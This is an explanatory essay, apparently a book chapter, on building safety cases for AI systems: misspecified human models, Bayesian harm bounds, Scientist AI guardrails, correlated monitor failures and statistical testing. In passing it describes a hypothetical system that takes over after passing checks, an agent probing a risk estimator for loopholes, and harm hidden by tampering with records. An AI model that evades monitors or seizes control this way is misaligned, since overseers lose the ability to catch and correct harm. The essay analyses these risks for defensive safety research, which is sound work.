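Unconditional obedience has a drawback too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Milli and colleagues' finding that a robot with a good model of an imperfectly rational human can do better than one that follows every order. But a robot with a bad model may be just as confident as one with a good model, so a designer can't tell from the robot's confidence which kind they have built.

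### When no hypothesis explains the human

A robot can sometimes notice that its model is wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let a robot arm estimate how well it understands the person guiding it. For each objective the person might have, the robot assumes that

probability of an input ∝ exp(−β × cost of that input under the objective).

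A large β means the person's inputs closely fit the objective, and β = 0 means they look random. Other methods usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the objective. A low β for every objective therefore suggests that the robot's list of objectives is missing something.

Suppose a person can push the robot's arm forward, sideways or down, or leave it alone. The robot considers two objectives. A forward push is best for saving time, and a sideways push is best for avoiding a laptop. Under each objective, the best input has a penalty of 0 and the others have a penalty of 1. The person wants the cup kept close to the table and pushes down five times. With β = 3, a downward push has a probability of 4.3% under either objective, compared with 25% if β = 0. The five pushes therefore favour β = 0 over β = 3 by a factor of about 6,400.

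This might also have caught Carey's sign error. The faulty robot assumed that the human errs less than 1% of the time. If it had treated that rate as unknown, repeated orders to stop would have been evidence against its whole model. But a low β could equally mean that the human is confused, and in the off-switch game an unreliable human is a reason not to defer. So the designer has to decide in advance that the robot will stop and ask when it can't explain the human's behaviour.

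The check also fails if a wrong objective happens to explain the inputs. Suppose the robot's list includes keeping away from a lamp overhead, and pushing the arm down is the best way to do that. The same five pushes now favour β = 3 over β = 0 by a factor of about 510, and the robot becomes confident that the person is worried about the lamp. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise, especially if it has many hypotheses. They expect that enough varied input would eventually expose the error, but they tested only motion-planning tasks with simple sets of objectives.

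Even perfect predictions of the human don't show that a system is safe. Carey imagines a system whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The system observes the human repeatedly choosing the good action, predicts every choice correctly and passes its check. It then takes over and always performs the bad action. This is econometric misspecification because the model fits the observed behaviour but links it to the wrong action.

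### The most cautious plausible theory

A system could instead calculate an upper limit on each action's probability of harm and refuse any action whose limit is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. An action is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member thinks so. A Bayesian system can be less restrictive by ignoring members whose theories are very improbable given the data.

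The system ranks its theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theorem applies if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability that any theory on the list gives. This holds for every action at every time, and the observations don't have to be independent.

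The proof bounds how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall. If the true theory generates the data, the ratio of any rival's likelihood to the true theory's likelihood averages at most 1. One over the true theory's posterior probability is a weighted sum of these ratios, so it never rises on average. A positive quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, and the theory stays on the list.

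Suppose the true theory had a prior probability of 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, so α must be below 0.05%.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 1% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is about 0.25%. But the cautious rule puts the upper limit at 60%, because theory C is still on the list. A developer who accepts a risk of up to 1% would therefore approve the action using the average but reject it using the cautious rule.

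Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten actions, and too high a reward set off an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories, including the true one, so 95% confidence would require an α below about 0.005%. With a very small α, the rule rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories.

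The cautious rule has an advantage over specification tests. One theory might be about harm that happens, while another is only about harm that somebody records. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no test could distinguish them and their relative probabilities stay the same. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay on the list, and the system can refuse an action that would cause harm by tampering with the records.

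### Is the true theory on the list?

If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, no positive α meets the theorem's condition, so there is no guarantee. Suppose the learner that fitted straight lines to 10,000 observations of y = x² is used to predict harm, which here means that y exceeds 0.9. Even the most pessimistic line that remains plausible gives harm at x = 1 a probability of less than 5%, when the true probability is 84%. Hundreds of the learner's observations exceed 0.9, but it treats them as noise.

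In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (July 2026) set out a safety argument for Scientist AI, a system designed to predict the world without having goals. They still require at least one correct model in the class the system considers. To defend this requirement, they argue that natural language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific theory, and they use a prior that gives every model in the class some weight.

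Even if the prior gives the true theory some weight, that weight may be too small for a useful limit. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, a prior that favours short descriptions might give it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In the 2024 theorem, 95% confidence would then require an α of about 4 × 10⁻³² or less. The list would include almost every theory the data hadn't ruled out, and some of those would predict that harmless actions lead to disaster. The developer would have to choose between keeping the guarantee, which would mean blocking nearly every action, and using a larger α without the guarantee.

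*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that averages the probability of harm across theories instead of using the most cautious theory. It compares the averaged probability if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it, allowing a margin for error. When two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages them and doesn't seek an experiment to choose between them. This avoids giving it a reason to interfere with the world, but people have to notice which experiment is needed.

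The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that behaves as if it had harmful goals. The probability of this is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but can't calculate either directly. Tests could show that R is too large, but they couldn't prove that it is small enough.

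Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given misjudgement and the misjudgements were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if one false belief (for example, that constant flattery is harmless) caused all 10,000 misjudgements, the share could be close to 1%.

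The theorem defines danger relative to the ideal Bayesian posterior, not the real world. If that posterior gives a real hazard too little probability, a predictor that reproduces it perfectly doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong when the model is misspecified, and that their theorems don't establish whether it gives the relevant hazards enough probability. Someone still has to check or assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

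*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. The published summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* is less careful and says readers can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence. The argument gives some reason to trust that the system isn't lying, but an honest system can still be confidently wrong.

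### Requiring several models to agree

Suppose three models review each proposed action and any of them can block it. Each misses 5% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, only 0.0125% of harmful actions would get past all three. But suppose 1% of harmful actions deceive every model for the same reason, and the remaining misses are independent. Then about 1.007% get through, about 80 times as many. Adding a fourth model with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 1.0003%.

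The argument therefore depends on how often all the models fail together. Chen found the shared misses on mathematics problems, not in monitoring, but they are a good reason not to assume that the models fail independently.

Building the guardrail from the same model as the agent makes shared errors more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier plan for Scientist AI, proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model as a short-term guardrail. If the agent came from that model too, both would have the same pretraining. The long-term plan is to train the system from scratch.

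A safety case can also depend on agreement between models to assign probabilities to its claims. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates. They argue that this is reproducible and potentially more transparent than asking people. Both advantages help an outside reviewer, but a panel of models with the same false belief could reproduce the same wrong probability every time.

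### Counting failures

Evaluators can test all three arguments against labelled outcomes from the conditions in which the system is used, without relying on the model's confidence. If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n.

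| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

To use this for the three reviewers, the developer has to count only harmful actions as trials and record how many get past all three.

Repeated trials of nearly the same situation add little. If 3,000 trials fall into 30 groups of 100, and the trials in each group all succeed or fail together, the developer has only 30 independent results and an upper limit on the failure rate of about 10%. The test must also resemble the system's use. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues worry that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions chosen at random, and the misses are independent, an agent that tries 100 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

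If people check only the cases that a system refers to them when it is unsure, they never see its confident errors, and the records may look reassuring for years. They can find these errors by also checking a random sample of the cases that the system handled alone. For GPT-4.1's science questions, a sample of five high-agreement answers would have had about a 96% chance of including an error. If a sample of 300 contained none, the error rate among such answers would probably be below 1%.

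No developer can run enough trials to test for very rare disasters. Three million independent tests might be possible for a simple classifier, but not for an agent that works for a day on each task. Some of the evidence therefore has to be an argument about how wrong the model could be.

### Limits from outside the model

A safety case can use outside knowledge, just as a bias-aware interval uses a limit on bias from somebody who knows how the instruments were made. Suppose an agent buys supplies and the bank refuses any payment above 1,000. However mistaken the agent is about a supplier, it can't lose more than 1,000 on one payment. The developer still has to consider ways around the limit, since the agent could lose 50,000 by making 50 payments of 1,000, which a daily limit on total payments would prevent.

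Carey's small shutdown module has the same purpose. The evidence for it would come from checking its code and testing whether the rest of the system could bypass it, so a sign error in the reward function wouldn't invalidate that evidence. But the module works only if somebody notices the problem and presses the button in time. A limit on payments works even if nobody notices, but it protects against only one kind of harm.

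Such limits can also make the claim easier to defend. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no risk with a weaker claim that losses above a stated size have at most a stated probability. A developer may be able to support the weaker claim with much more confidence.

### The error that would reverse the conclusion

A developer that can't establish how much error the models share can report how much shared error would change the decision. Suppose the three reviewer models each miss 5% of harmful actions and are acceptable only if together they let through fewer than 0.5%. They become unacceptable if about 0.49% of harmful actions deceive all three for a common reason, which is only a tenth of each model's misses. Someone assessing the safety case can ask whether such a small overlap is plausible. To rule out a larger overlap with 95% confidence, the developer would need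 about 600 independent harmful test actions without a joint failure.

The same calculation works for a Bayesian guardrail. In the example with theories A, B and C, the average probability of harm was 0.25% and the developer accepted up to 1%. If harm has a 50% probability when the true theory isn't on the list, the overall probability of harm exceeds 1% once the chance of a missing theory is above about 1.5%. If a missing theory would make harm certain, that threshold falls to about 0.75%. The posterior can't be used to estimate the chance of a missing theory, because it divides all of its probability among the theories on the list.

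Barrett and colleagues suggest that a safety case might reach higher confidence if several different arguments supported the same claim. Suppose either of two arguments would be sufficient and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If those chances are independent, both arguments are wrong only 1% of the time. But they might share a false assumption, for instance that the test cases resemble the system's real use. Confidence in the claim falls below 95% if the chance of such a shared flaw exceeds about 4.7%, which is nearly half of each argument's 10% chance of being wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking people outside the company to look for such flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.
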